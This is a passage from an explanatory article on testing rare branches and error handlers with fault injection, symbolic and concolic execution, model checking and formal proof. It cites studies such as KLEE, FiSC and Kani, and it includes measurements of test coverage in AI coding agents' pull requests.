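- **The simulated failure is too simple.** FIFUZZ skips the chosen call and returns an error, as if nothing had happened. A real disk write may store half the data before it fails.
- **The list omits an operation.** Testers may remember reading and writing but forget locking. SQLite lists an I/O error while obtaining a lock among the past causes of damaged databases.
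- **The tool supports only some kinds of error.** Wasabi injects exceptions, but about 30% of the retry code in the study responded to error codes. Stoica and colleagues left the Kafka messaging system out of their tests for this reason.
- **The operation appears to succeed.** The broken HDFS client that misread its data signalled no failure of its own, so a list of failing calls would not have included it.
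- **The list is out of date.** The library that HBase depended on gained a new error in an upgrade.

A coverage report can reveal some of these omissions. If a handler still hasn't run after the team injects every fault on the list, either the list is incomplete or the handler is unreachable. The team should also check the list against a library's documentation after upgrading that library.

SQLite's developers keep apparently unreachable checks but mark each one as "always" or "never" true. During most testing, the program raises an alarm if a marked condition has the wrong value, so the tests also check the developers' assumptions. SQLite has full MC/DC, but its developers warn that this target discourages defensive code and that programs which meet it tend to be more vulnerable to fuzzing.

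### How often developers test exceptions

Most test suites trigger some exceptions, but usually only a few in each function. In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) recorded every exception that occurred while the test suites of 25 Python systems ran. The tests called 5,372 functions, of which 1,150 raised at least one exception. Half of these raised an exception in at most 10% of their calls. Across the 1,150 functions, the median number of calls that raised an exception was four. One function in Pylint, a Python code checker, was called over a million times and raised one exception.

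A function can be well tested even if a low percentage of its test calls raise an exception. A function in Python's calendar library raises an exception for month numbers outside 1 to 12. Its tests called it 221 times and triggered the exception three times, which may well be enough for such a simple rule. A high percentage can also be misleading. A function in Flask, a web framework, raised an exception in 98% of its calls because it normally uses the exception to determine that one file path is not inside another.

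The study also can't show how many handlers the tests missed. The other 4,222 functions raised no exceptions, but some may be unable to fail and others may have untested failure paths.

### Exception tests by AI coding agents

AI coding agents can now submit pull requests, proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,882 of these requests in Python and Java and measured test coverage for 1,877 that the maintainers had accepted. Agents had added 1,356 lines in Python and 43 in Java to try-catch blocks, the construct that contains exception handlers. The tests missed 81% of the Python lines and 86% of the Java lines.

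With only 43 lines, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 73% to 93%, and the real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring lines tend to be executed together. In Python, tests missed 63% of the assignments that agents added, so much of the ordinary code was untested too. In Java they missed only 16% of assignments, so the gap in error handling stands out much more there.

The study did not measure human pull requests, so it doesn't show that agents test their handlers less than people do. It also labelled each line by the innermost construct around it, so an assignment inside a handler may have counted as an assignment rather than as part of the handler. The percentages are therefore not exactly the share of handlers that never ran.

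Agents often wrote tests, but most of these did not improve coverage of the new code. Among the accepted requests that changed tests, average coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, but only 36% of the Java requests and 22% of the Python ones showed any gain. About three-quarters of the Python requests without a gain had added new tests. A reviewer should therefore measure coverage of the changed lines rather than assume that new tests exercise them.

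A generated test that reaches a new handler may still check only that something catches the exception, as did most of the retry tests that Stoica and colleagues found. Such a test would pass even if the handler leaked memory or retried forever.

Agents also tend to overlook problems that nobody has described to them. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents Foresight-SWE, a benchmark of 212 real programming tasks in which the original developer's change introduced a defect that a later change repaired. The researchers give the agent only the original task and check whether its solution works and avoids that defect. Eleven models solved an average of 60.7% of the tasks, but solved only 14.8% without introducing the defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 24.5% without introducing it.

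Many of these defects have nothing to do with error handlers. In 129 of the 212 cases, the test for the defect failed because the program gave a wrong result, not because it raised an exception. In one case, developers changed the testing tool pytest to recognise virtual environments (separate sets of installed packages) by a standard marker file. Environments created by the package manager conda don't have this file, so pytest collected tests from installed packages by mistake. This rare condition didn't make any operation fail, so there was no error to handle.

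The researchers chose only tasks with defects that human developers and reviewers had missed, so the benchmark can't show whether agents have less foresight than people.

When the researchers described the defect to five of the models, the models repaired 91.2% of the cases on average. Recognising the problem was much harder than fixing it. Asking models to consider unstated edge cases helped some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 18.4% to 31.6% on the stricter measure, though its success on the original tasks fell by about two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 got worse on both measures. Asking Claude Opus 5 to review its own work raised its score from 24.5% to 35.8%, but its success on the original tasks fell from 77.8% to 68.4%.

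Fault injection could be a useful complement because it gives the agent a specific failure to repair instead of requiring it to anticipate one. Patel and colleagues did not test this, and it would help only with defects that an injected failure can trigger.

Evidence from accepted code is more favourable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how often maintainers reversed changes within 90 days of accepting them. They reversed 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. But 90 days may be too short to reveal faults in rare branches. In Foresight-SWE, the median time between the original change and the repair was 88 days, so about half of those defects would have lasted beyond Kraishan's 90-day limit.

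## Finding inputs for rare branches with symbolic execution

The division fault in the backup function occurs when the program reads two valid speeds that happen to be equal. Fault injection would not have found it, because no operation has to fail first. A tester may think of that case, but a large program can depend on thousands of such values, many of them obscured by several calculations, and symbolic execution derives them from the code.

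### Deriving the division fault

The function is the one from the earlier examples:

```
if (primary_failed or sensors_disagree) and airborne:
    engage_backup()
gain = limit / (speed - stall)
```

A symbolic execution tool runs this code without choosing any values. It replaces the three conditions with the symbols P, S and A, and the two speeds with v and s, which are 32-bit whole numbers in this example. When the program tests whether the primary has failed, P could be true or false, so the tool forks. It copies the program's state, continues one copy with the constraint "P" and continues the other with "not P". Each copy accumulates a path condition, the constraint on the inputs that makes the program follow that particular path. With short-circuit evaluation, the decision produces five paths:

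| Path condition at the division | Backup engages |
|---|---|
| P and A | yes |
| P and not A | no |
| not P and S and A | yes |
| not P and S and not A | no |
| not P and not S | no |

All five paths then reach the division, where the tool adds a branch that the programmer never wrote, for a divisor of zero. On the path in the top row, it passes this formula to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist:

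P ∧ A ∧ (v − s = 0)

The solver might return P and A true, with both speeds at 60. The tool saves these values as a test that reproduces the failure when run on the ordinary program. It then continues along the same path with the constraint v − s ≠ 0 to look for later faults.

The solver could also have returned zero for both speeds, which a reviewer might dismiss because an aircraft doesn't fly at zero speed. Testers therefore give the tool realistic input ranges, such as a stall speed between 40 and 80. They also have to define which results are wrong, because the tool detects division by zero automatically but reports a negative gain only if somebody has added a check such as `assert gain > 0`. With that check and a limit of 600, the solver might return a speed of 59 and a stall speed of 60, which give a gain of −600.

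Random testing would take far longer. If the stall speed is 60 and the tester draws 32-bit speeds at random, only one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values triggers the division by zero. At 100 tests a second, finding it takes about 16 months on average. If the path also required a second exact 32-bit match, the average would rise to nearly six billion years, but a solver would only have a second simple equation to solve, which adds hardly any work.

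### Concolic execution

Concolic execution, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", runs the program on one concrete input at a time while recording the path condition. To find the next input, the tool negates one constraint in the path condition, keeps only the constraints before it, and solves the result.

Suppose that the starting input is FFT with a speed of 120 and a stall speed of 60. Its path condition is "not P, not S, v − s ≠ 0". If the solver leaves unconstrained inputs at their previous values, the search continues like this:

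| Input already run | Constraint negated | New input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | v − s ≠ 0 | FFT with both speeds at 60 | Division by zero |
| FFT | not S | FTT | Backup engages |
| FFT | not P | TFT | Backup engages |
| FTT | A | FTF | Backup stays off |
| TFT | A | TFF | Backup stays off |

These inputs happen to include the four tests that achieved MC/DC on this function. Their expected results still have to come from the requirements.

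A concolic tool restarts the program for every new input, which wastes a lot of work if the negated branch lies deep in the program. *Compiling WebAssembly Concolic Execution with Staging, Continuations, and Snapshots (Extended Version)* (2026) tries to reduce this repeated work. A forking tool runs the shared beginning only once, but it can get stuck there. According to S2E's *Analyzing large programs using concolic execution*, a forking search may keep choosing paths that never leave a loop, and solving becomes slower as paths get longer. The S2E tool therefore also offers a concolic mode.

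### Exploring error handlers

The result of an operating system call can be a symbol too. In the word processor example, let r be the result of forcing the text onto the disk, with 0 for success and −1 for failure. If the program checks r, the tool forks at that check and explores the error handler as another path. If the programmer forgot the check, the tool does not fork there, but the tester can assert that r is 0 whenever the program reports a successful save. The solver then returns r = −1 as a counterexample.

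KLEE, a symbolic execution tool for C programs, redirects operating system calls to models written in ordinary C. The original version modelled roughly 40 calls in about 2,500 lines of code. When a program opens a file with a symbolic name, KLEE explores one path for each file the name could match and another on which the call fails. It can also simulate failures such as a full disk.

The injection loop in the previous section combined each failure with one fixed workload. Symbolic execution combines each failure with every input that leads to the same call, so it can find a handler that fails only for certain file contents. Like fault injection, it covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to include.

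### KLEE's original results

*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) reported results for all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix commands for tasks such as listing and copying files. KLEE ran for about an hour on each program, and its tests covered 84.5% of the lines, compared with 67.7% for the tests the developers had written over 15 years. Simulating system call failures raised KLEE's overall coverage only from 79.9% to 84.5%, but it raised coverage of `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory, from 21.2% to 72.6%. About half of the lines in `pwd` therefore ran only after a system call had failed.

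KLEE found 56 serious bugs across 452 programs, including other Unix tools and an operating system kernel. Ten were in Coreutils, and three of those had been there for at least 15 years. One was in `pr`, which lays out text files for printing. Its code relied on the remainder after a division never being negative. Backspaces in the file could make the column position negative, and `pr` then wrote past the end of its memory buffer.

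Cadar and colleagues also gave a random tester slightly more time than KLEE on 15 of the Coreutils programs. The random tests covered less code than the developers' tests on average, and KLEE covered more than either. Running 44% more random tests raised average coverage by only 1%, because the extra tests mostly repeated earlier paths.

The coverage comparison overstates KLEE's advantage because the developers' tests usually check that the output is correct, whereas KLEE checked only for low-level errors and failed assertions. To check the output as well, the researchers ran Coreutils programs against their equivalents in BusyBox, a smaller collection for embedded systems, and looked for inputs on which their outputs differed. They found that the BusyBox version of `comm`, which compares files, treated two different files as identical.

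### Fuzzing and language models

Fuzzers run quickly but get stuck at conditions that random changes to the input rarely satisfy, so many tools combine them with a solver. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes one such tool, Driller, which runs a fuzzer until it has found no new code for a set period. Driller then applies symbolic execution to the input where the fuzzer stalled and passes the new inputs back to the fuzzer.

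A solver can satisfy every constraint and still produce an input that the program rejects because its format is invalid. Tu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation*, studied programs that read XML, SQL, JavaScript and JSON. Between 85.3% and 99.9% of the inputs from Z3, a widely used solver, were invalid, so the programs rejected them before reaching deeper code. In one case, the constraint required a character code at least as high as that of "9". Z3 chose "9", which turned the JavaScript keyword `return` into `r9turn`. Their tool, Cottontail, uses a language model to solve the constraint and complete the text around it. It achieved about 14% higher line coverage than two conventional concolic tools and found six new vulnerabilities.

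*Agentic Concolic Execution*, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, presents ConcoLLMic, which relies more heavily on a language model. One agent reads a record of the run, picks an unexecuted branch and describes what an input must do to reach it, in plain language if that is simplest. Another agent finds such an input, using Z3 or short programs it writes where they help. The tool then runs the program on that input and keeps the input if it reaches the target branch or any other new code.

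In the calculator program `bc`, the target was the code that handles a failed memory request. The agent wrote a replacement memory allocation function that failed from the 30th request onward, compiled it, and ran `bc` with it. This is the fault injection described in the previous section, except that nobody had listed the failure in advance.

On eight C and C++ programs, ConcoLLMic covered 115% more branches on average than the best conventional symbolic tool and 81% more than AFL++, a leading fuzzer, even though it usually stopped within six hours and the others ran for 48. Part of the difference arises because the older tools support network input and C++ code poorly. AFL++ did better on one program, a library for reading YAML files. Across these and four mixed-language programs, ConcoLLMic found 11 new bugs, and each conventional symbolic tool found between one and five of them. Each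 input took ConcoLLMic 69 seconds and cost $0.21, whereas SymCC, one of the conventional tools, can generate more than 700 a minute. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the time and cost per input are probably out of date.

Such gains do not come from the language model's inputs alone. *ConcoLixir* (2026) reported mean coverage on a set of Python test programs of 93.2% for a language model combined with concolic execution, 84.6% for concolic execution alone and 81.7% for the model's inputs alone. The combination's advantage over concolic execution alone was not statistically significant on this set (p = 0.065), but the evidence was stronger on real-world code. On purely numerical programs, concolic execution alone reached 100% and the combination reached 95.6%.

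### Letting an agent write the model

Language models can also write the models of databases and libraries that symbolic execution needs, which programmers previously had to write by hand. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues tested this on 11 Python web applications with more than a million lines of code. An agent wrote a model of the database and a contract for each of 5,406 functions, stating what must be true before the function runs and what must be true when it finishes. CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, then searched for inputs that broke the contracts.

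CrossHair could execute only 4.5% of the functions without the agent's model and 81% with it. It reported a violation in 2,113 functions, but only 241 of these reports identified real bugs. Most of the others came from situations that the real database could not produce or from inputs that the application would have rejected earlier. The researchers therefore had an agent try to reproduce every suspected bug on the unmodified application, which left 221 that CrossHair had found.

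Many of these bugs involved unusual but permitted inputs. One program checked that a string contained only digits and then converted it to a number. Python accepts the superscript ² as a digit but can't convert it, so the program raised an exception. In the chat application Zulip, a 108-character password caused a server error because it exceeded a library's 100-character limit.

The same language model found 1,824 bugs by simply reading the code, while the whole pipeline found 1,050, including 829 that the agent noticed while writing contracts. But CrossHair found 45 bugs that the model missed both times. One of the researchers reviewed samples without knowing which method had found each bug and judged about 70% from each method to be real. For a team that can use only one method, having the model read the code is probably the better choice, but symbolic execution adds corner cases that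 a reader tends to overlook.

### What stops the search

Each independent "if" doubles the number of paths through a program. Researchers call this growth path explosion. The University of Maryland's *Concolic Execution* (2026) lists all eight paths for an example with three branches. With 30 branches there are 1,073,741,824 paths, which would take a tool about 12 days at 1,000 paths a second. With 40, it would take about 35 years. In KLEE's original evaluation, even the small program `hostid` reached 95,982 simultaneous states with one gigabyte of memory.

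Two tests can be enough to run both sides of all 30 branches, so tools don't need to explore every path to achieve high coverage. KLEE favours states that are close to unexecuted code, and needed an average of 37 tests per Coreutils program. The paths it skips may still contain faults that depend on a particular combination of branches.

Other features of programs stop or weaken the search in different ways:

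- **Loops.** The FFmpeg flaw needs a frame with 65,536 slices. A tool that started from an ordinary video would have to follow a path through the slice-handling code 65,536 times, and every decision inside that code would multiply the number of paths.
- **Floating point.** Some tools replace a symbol they can't handle with one concrete value. If the speeds in the backup function were floating-point numbers and the tool fixed them at 120 and 60, it would miss the division fault. On 26 small floating-point programs, Luo and colleagues measured branch coverage of 38% for KLEE, 65% for a version with special floating-point support and 78% for ConcoLLMic. The special version had taken its developers more than 10 months.
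- **Concurrency.** Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each order may lead to different results. *ConCovUp* (2026) uses a language model to find inputs that bring threads into contact through shared memory. Its coverage of such contacts depended heavily on the model, with 55.9% for GPT 5.4 and 28.1% for Kimi K2.5.
- **Libraries and difficult operations.** A solver can't usually work backwards from a hash, a scrambled summary of some data, to an input that produces it. In the CrossHair study, text patterns, dates and code written in C also caused difficulty, and 18.7% of the functions remained blocked even with the agent's model.

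### When a solver finds no input

If a search produces no input for a branch, either no such input exists or the tool failed to find one. Suppose that a programmer repairs the division and adds a defensive check:

```
if speed > stall:
    margin = speed - stall
    if margin <= 0:
        report_fault()
    gain = limit / margin
else:
    gain = max_gain
```

To reach `report_fault()`, an input must satisfy

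(v > s) ∧ (v − s ≤ 0)

This is a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, but not with signed 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If v is 2,000,000,000 and s is −2,000,000,000, the difference of four billion doesn't fit, and most processors wrap it round to −294,967,296. A tool that models the individual bits, as KLEE does, will therefore return this input.

If the tester restricts both speeds to between 0 and 1,000, no overflow is possible and the solver can prove that the formula has no solution. The branch is then infeasible, meaning that no permitted input reaches it. The proof covers about a million combinations of speeds without testing each one, but it depends on the restriction, so the team also has to show that earlier code enforces the range.

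A timeout proves nothing of the kind. The solver may have been a second away from an answer, or it may never have found one. The tester's report should keep these outcomes separate:

| Outcome | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|
| The solver returns an input, and running it reaches the branch | The branch is reachable |
| The solver proves that one path condition has no solution | That path is infeasible, but another may reach the branch |
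| It proves this for every path to the branch | The branch is infeasible under the stated input ranges and environment model |
| It proves this for every path up to a loop limit | The branch is infeasible within that limit |
| The solver or the search runs out of time | The tool did not reach the branch in the time allowed |

The method in *Towards Bounded Infeasible Code Detection* (2012) generates tests for all the statements it can reach and guarantees that the rest are infeasible, but only for the chosen number of loop repetitions. With a limit of 1,000 repetitions, such a tool could correctly classify a branch as infeasible within that limit even though the branch runs on the 1,001st.

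Complete searches are also rare in large applications. CrossHair explored every path in only 3.6% of the functions in the web application study. In another 28.6%, it checked at least 25 paths without finding a violation, which Granberry and colleagues treat as evidence, not proof. They are cautious even about the complete searches, because the agent's database model could be wrong.

Language models make the distinction more important. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) points out that if a model proposes an input, the tester can run it and compare the path it takes with the intended one. A model's claim that no input exists can't be checked as simply. Luo and colleagues examined 50 of ConcoLLMic's failed attempts on an audio program. In 36% the target was unreachable in that build, but in 24% the agent had described the path incorrectly. They conclude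 that concolic execution based on language models can't serve as program verification.

### Resolving coverage gaps

*Towards exhaustive branch coverage with PathCrawler* (2021), which describes a test generator for C, defines exhaustive coverage as having, for each coverage target, either an input that reaches it or an explanation of why none exists. That is close to what an assessor of level A software needs. If the tool returns an input, the testers know which case they missed, and if it proves the target infeasible, they can stop trying to write a test for it.

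The same reasoning applies to individual MC/DC targets. Consider this decision:

```
if speed > 60 and speed > 50:
```

To show that the second condition matters, a test would have to make the first condition true and the second false. The speed would then have to be both above 60 and at most 50, so full MC/DC is impossible here. Because the contradiction lies within the decision, the proof holds for every path that leads to it, and the tool doesn't have to enumerate them. The second condition is redundant, and the programmer can delete it or, if one of the numbers is a mistake, correct that number.

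Under DO-178C, the decision to delete an infeasible branch depends on whether the code is dead, deactivated or defensive. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) notes that programs generated from high-level models often contain unreachable code, because the generator fails to remove conditions that can never hold. Depending on its policy, the team can justify the coverage gap, change the model or the generator, or clean up the generated code.

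The check on the margin is defensive code, so the team would probably keep it in case corrupted memory produces an impossible speed. The proof shows why no test of the complete program reaches it with valid speeds. To test the response, the team can call the function in isolation with 2,000,000,000 and −2,000,000,000, the values the solver found before the tester restricted the range.

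## Proving error handlers correct with model checking and deductive verification

A solver can prove that a branch is unreachable, but most error handlers are reachable, so the team needs to know whether they behave correctly in every situation that can trigger them. Model checking searches all the states of a model for one that violates a stated property. Deductive verification proves the property from the code in logical steps that a computer checks. Both methods can cover cases that nobody thought to test, provided that the stated property is the right one and the program's environment is described accurately.

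### A recovery protocol with five states

Suppose that a program saves a record while holding a lock, so that no other part of the program can read the record when it is half written. If the write fails, an error handler restores the old version:

```
save():
    take lock
    write record
    if the write failed:
        recover()
    release lock

recover():
    take lock
    restore old record
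    release lock
```

The handler takes the lock because other parts of the program also call the handler. But `save()` already holds the lock when it calls the handler, and a simple lock blocks any thread that requests it, including the one holding it, until the lock is released.

A model describes the program as a set of states and the transitions between them. This one needs only five states:

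| State | What happens next | Lock | Record | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A save begins and takes the lock | Free | Intact | 1 |
| 1 | The program writes the record | Held | Intact | 2 if the write succeeds, 3 if it fails |
| 2 | The program releases the lock | Held | Intact | 0 |
| 3 | The program calls the handler | Held | Damaged | 4 |
| 4 | The handler waits for the lock | Held | Damaged | None |

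The checker also needs properties to test. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a survey of methods at Amazon's cloud computing business, Brooker and Desai describe the two usual kinds. A safety property means nothing bad happens, and a progress (or liveness) property means something good eventually happens. Here the safety property is that the record is intact whenever the lock is free. The progress property is that every save eventually finishes, returning the program to state 0.

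The search starts in state 0 and keeps a list of the states it has visited. State 0 leads to state 1, which leads to states 2 and 3. State 2 leads back to state 0, which is already on the list, so the search does not continue from there. State 3 leads to state 4, which has no next state, so a save that gets there can never finish. The checker returns the path 0, 1, 3, 4 as a counterexample, in which the save takes the lock, fails to write, calls the handler and waits forever.

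The safety property holds throughout because the lock is free only in state 0. Checking only safety would therefore have missed that the program hangs on the first failed write.

One repair is to remove the lock operations from `recover()` and require its callers to hold the lock. State 3 then leads to state 2 when the handler has restored the record, state 4 disappears, and both properties hold. If the code instead releases the lock before calling the handler, the checker reports a safety violation, because this adds a state in which the lock is free and the record is damaged.

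This result assumes that restoring the record always works. If it can fail and the handler retries, state 3 also leads back to itself, and a permanently broken disk keeps the program there. The checker returns that loop as a counterexample to the progress property. The team then has to limit the retries or state the assumption that the disk eventually works again.

### Bounded model checking

Real programs have far too many states to list in a table. Bounded model checking makes the search manageable by limiting how often each loop can run. The tool replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and translates the resulting program into one formula:

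(the steps of the program) ∧ (at least one check fails)

If a solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, every check passes in every run within the limit. This formula covers all the paths, whereas symbolic execution usually solves a separate formula for each path.

After the last copy, the tool also adds an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop has finished. Suppose a handler can try an operation five times and the tester sets the limit to three. The assertion fails because the loop may need a fourth repetition, so the tester knows the result is incomplete. With a limit of five, the assertion passes and the result covers every run of the loop. If the tester switches the assertion off and leaves the limit at three, the tool does not report a fault on the fourth attempt.

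Model checking can take too long even when the maximum number of loop repetitions is known. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's model checker for Rust and applies it to Firecracker, the program that runs virtual machines for the AWS Lambda service. One Firecracker function finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers with a loop that repeats at most 93 times. A limit of 94 is therefore sufficient, but with that limit Kani had not finished after an hour.

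A loop invariant avoids the copies. It is a property that holds before the loop starts and after each repetition, so by induction it holds however often the loop runs. The tool only has to check one repetition, starting from any state in which the invariant holds. In the Firecracker function, the invariant is that each repetition preserves the common divisors of the two numbers. The programmer also names a quantity that shrinks with each repetition, which proves that the loop ends. With these annotations, Kani finished in 0.54 seconds.

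In the quick proof, however, Delmas and colleagues showed only that the result is greater than zero, which would also be true of a function that always returned 1. They did not prove the more natural property, that the result divides both inputs, because the solver could not complete that step automatically. Anyone told that a function is "verified" should therefore first check which property was proved.

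### Moving the division fault to the callers

Deductive verification usually works with contracts, whose two parts are the precondition, what a function requires of its inputs, and the postcondition, what it promises about its result. The gain calculation from the backup function needs one precondition:

```
compute_gain(limit, speed, stall):
    requires speed > stall
    return limit / (speed - stall)
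```

The proof assumes that speed > stall. Subtracting the stall speed from both sides gives speed − stall > 0, so the divisor is never zero. The argument covers every permitted pair of speeds.

The 32-bit subtraction can also overflow and wrap round. The division is still safe, because the true difference lies between 1 and 2^32 − 1, and only multiples of 2^32 wrap round to zero. But the wrapped difference can be negative, and so can the gain. To prevent this, the contract must also require a stall speed of at least zero, which makes overflow impossible, and a non-negative limit.

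Every caller must now show that the speed is greater than the stall speed. This one can:

```
if speed > stall:
    gain = compute_gain(limit, speed, stall)
else:
    gain = max_gain
```

The call happens only if the test succeeded, so the tool accepts it. If another caller passes two sensor readings directly to the function, the tool reports that call as unproved. The programmer can add a test before the call or give the caller the same precondition, which its own callers must then satisfy.

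The duty can be passed no further than the point where the readings enter the program, because a contract cannot guarantee that an aircraft flies faster than its stall speed. The program has to test the readings there and provide a branch for when the test fails. The contract therefore determines where the rare branch must be, but somebody still has to specify what the branch does and verify that `max_gain` is a safe response.

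A contract can also prevent the deadlock in the recovery protocol. If `recover()` has the precondition that its caller holds the lock and the postcondition that the record is intact, the tool can check that every call meets the precondition and that the handler ensures the postcondition.

Contracts let a team verify a large program in pieces. When Kani verifies a function, it assumes the precondition and checks the postcondition. When it verifies a caller, it can replace the function with its contract, checking the precondition at the call and assuming only the postcondition about the result. An unverified caller doesn't get this check and can still pass two equal speeds.

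### Searching the crashes of a file system

File systems have some of the hardest recovery code to test, because the power can fail at any moment. If 20 blocks of data are waiting to be written and the disk may write them in any order, a power cut can leave any subset of them written, so a single crash can leave the disk in any of 1,048,576 states.

In *Using Model Checking to Find Serious File System Errors*, Yang, Twohey and colleagues (2004) ran the Linux kernel with a simulated disk inside a model checker called FiSC. FiSC starts with an empty disk and tries operations such as creating, renaming and deleting files from each state it reaches. As the file system changes data, FiSC generates disk states that a crash could leave, runs the repair program on each and compares the result with the files that should have survived. It also makes calls such as memory allocations fail, by default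 one at a time.

FiSC found 32 serious bugs in three widely used file systems, ext3, JFS and ReiserFS, and in closely related code. Ten of them could permanently destroy data that the file system had already stored safely, in some cases including the root directory. By publication, the developers had fixed 21 of the 32 and confirmed nine more.

All three file systems had the same recovery bug. Each keeps a journal, a record of changes that it writes to the disk before making them. After a crash, the recovery program repeats the changes in the journal and then clears it. The recovery programs didn't force the repeated changes onto the disk before clearing the journal, so a second crash could leave the disk with neither the changes nor the record of them.

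The ext3 recovery program did contain a line for this purpose, but when the developers moved the code out of the kernel, they defined the instruction on that line to do nothing. Any test that recovered from a crash would have covered the line and passed. The fault appeared only if a second crash came at the wrong moment and the disk had written its blocks in an unlucky order. FiSC found no bugs of this kind while it simulated the recovery program's writes in their original order, but it found them in all three file systems once it tried other orders.

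Model checking was also useful for checking bug fixes. After FiSC reported two crashes in JFS's code for abandoning a failed transaction, the developers sent a patch that fixed both. A full search of the patched code found a new crash within seconds. A second patch fixed that crash, but the next search found that the repair program could now delete a whole directory, which was worse than the original fault.

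The search was far from complete. It recorded about 10,800 states on ext3 and only 630 on ReiserFS before the machine ran out of memory. FiSC used at most 15 files and directories, so it missed faults that appear only when a directory grows large enough to change its internal structure. It also ran one operation at a time, so operations never interfered with each other. The researchers encountered the deadlock from the recovery protocol in their own checking code too, which paused a write halfway and then waited for a lock that the write held.

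Adapting FiSC to a new file system could take more than a week, so two of the researchers worked with a colleague to build a lighter tool, *eXplode* (Yang, Sar and Engler, 2006). eXplode checks a live system through a special disk driver. Wherever one of six kernel functions can fail, it explores both success and failure, and it also simulates crashes during recovery. It found 36 bugs, with at least one in every system the team checked, including ten file systems, a database and three version control systems. In one run on ext3, it checked 230,744 crashes in about 20 hours and stopped only because Linux leaked memory every time it mounted or unmounted a disk.

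The three version control systems, which store successive versions of a project's files, had a bug similar to the one in the word processor example. Each renamed a temporary file over the old version without first forcing the temporary file's contents onto the disk. eXplode found the bug by simulating a crash after each save. Fault injection would not have revealed it by making calls fail, because the programs never made the call that forces the contents onto the disk.

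### Error codes that callers ignore

A recovery procedure cannot work if the code that detects a failure does not report it. *EIO* (Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues, 2008) measured how often this happened in Linux's file systems and three major types of storage driver. Their tool traced 34 basic error codes, such as "input/output error", from the functions that return them through the chain of callers, without running the code or searching its states.

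Of 9,022 calls that could return one of these codes, the caller discarded it in 1,153 (13%). That count excludes 39 false alarms that the researchers removed by hand, mostly cases where the caller checked for the failure in another way. File systems ignored 19.6% of the errors from write operations but only 4.3% of those from reads. Ignoring a failed write is usually more dangerous, because a program will often notice that it failed to read its data but may report success after a failed write.

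One of the discarded error codes came from journal recovery. The kernel's recovery function forced the replayed changes onto the disk but ignored the result, so it could not detect a failed write. The researchers injected disk failures in a few such places and confirmed that the errors went unreported.

Programmers probably discarded most of the error codes deliberately. About 870 of the 1,153 discarded codes came from functions whose results more than half of the callers ignored. Gunawi and colleagues suspect that programmers often ignored an error because the file system had no way to recover from it. Some omissions may also be harmless, such as those in 53 of the 54 calls to the function that unregisters a file system.

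The analysis of all the file systems took 47 seconds, so a team could run it after every change. But it counted an error as handled if the code only tested for it, even if the handler was empty or wrong. FiSC took much more effort to set up and examined only the runs it generated, but it could show that a handler destroyed data. Teams should start with the faster analysis, which takes less effort, and use FiSC at a later stage.

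### Amazon's proofs of Rust code

Amazon uses model checking on both designs and finished code. Its engineers model designs in languages such as P, which represents a system as state machines that send each other messages. Brooker and Desai report that a P model exposed several design bugs before the storage service S3 changed how it keeps data consistent. Amazon's checking of code began with C programs. According to *Code‐level model checking in the software development workflow at Amazon Web Services*, four years of this work covered hypervisors, boot loaders and encryption code, and required reasonable and predictable effort.

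Kani applies this approach to Rust. A developer writes a proof harness, which resembles a unit test but leaves the inputs unspecified, so that the result covers every possible input. Kani automatically checks for faults such as division by zero, overflow and access beyond the end of an array. Delmas and colleagues report that it found eleven bugs that testing and fuzzing had missed in industrial Rust projects.

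The largest application so far is to Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that offers cash rewards for verifying it. Volunteers and staff wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in the first 16 months, but the growth in new contracts had stalled after about 11 months, around October 2025. The team then built a tool that wrote 16,748 harnesses automatically, of which Kani verified 11,970. The rest failed because of timeouts, unsupported features or missing models.

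The automatic proofs cover about 35% of the library's 33,955 functions. They mostly show that a function does not cause certain kinds of memory fault. Only 989 functions, about 3%, have been proved to satisfy a written contract, and many of those contracts also concern memory safety. Kani does not check for data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination, or for violations of some of Rust's pointer rules. The coverage is impressive for a library of this size, but it does not establish that a function returns the right answer.

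### Replacing tests with proofs under DO-333

DO-333, the supplement that allows proofs to replace some tests under DO-178C, addresses three kinds of formal method, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems: deductive methods, model checking and abstract interpretation.

Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges of values instead of individual ones. If the speed lies between 90 and 300 and the stall speed between 40 and 80, the difference lies between 10 and 260, so dividing by it is safe. If the speed can be as low as 41, the range becomes −39 to 260. A tool that tracks only ranges then warns about a division by zero even inside the branch where speed > stall, because it does not record how the two values are related. Abstract interpretation can cover a whole program automatically, but it produces false alarms like this one.

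A proof may replace the tests of a requirement if the team has stated the requirement in precise mathematical notation and justified every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as proved when the property can be false. If the proof concerns the source code, the team must show that the result still holds for the object code, normally by tracing one to the other.

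Structural coverage shows which code the tests missed, so it has no meaning where a proof has replaced the tests. DO-333 asks for other evidence to serve the same purpose:

| What the team must show | What this means for the backup function |
|---|---|
| The proof covers each requirement completely | The backup engages for every combination of inputs that calls for it |
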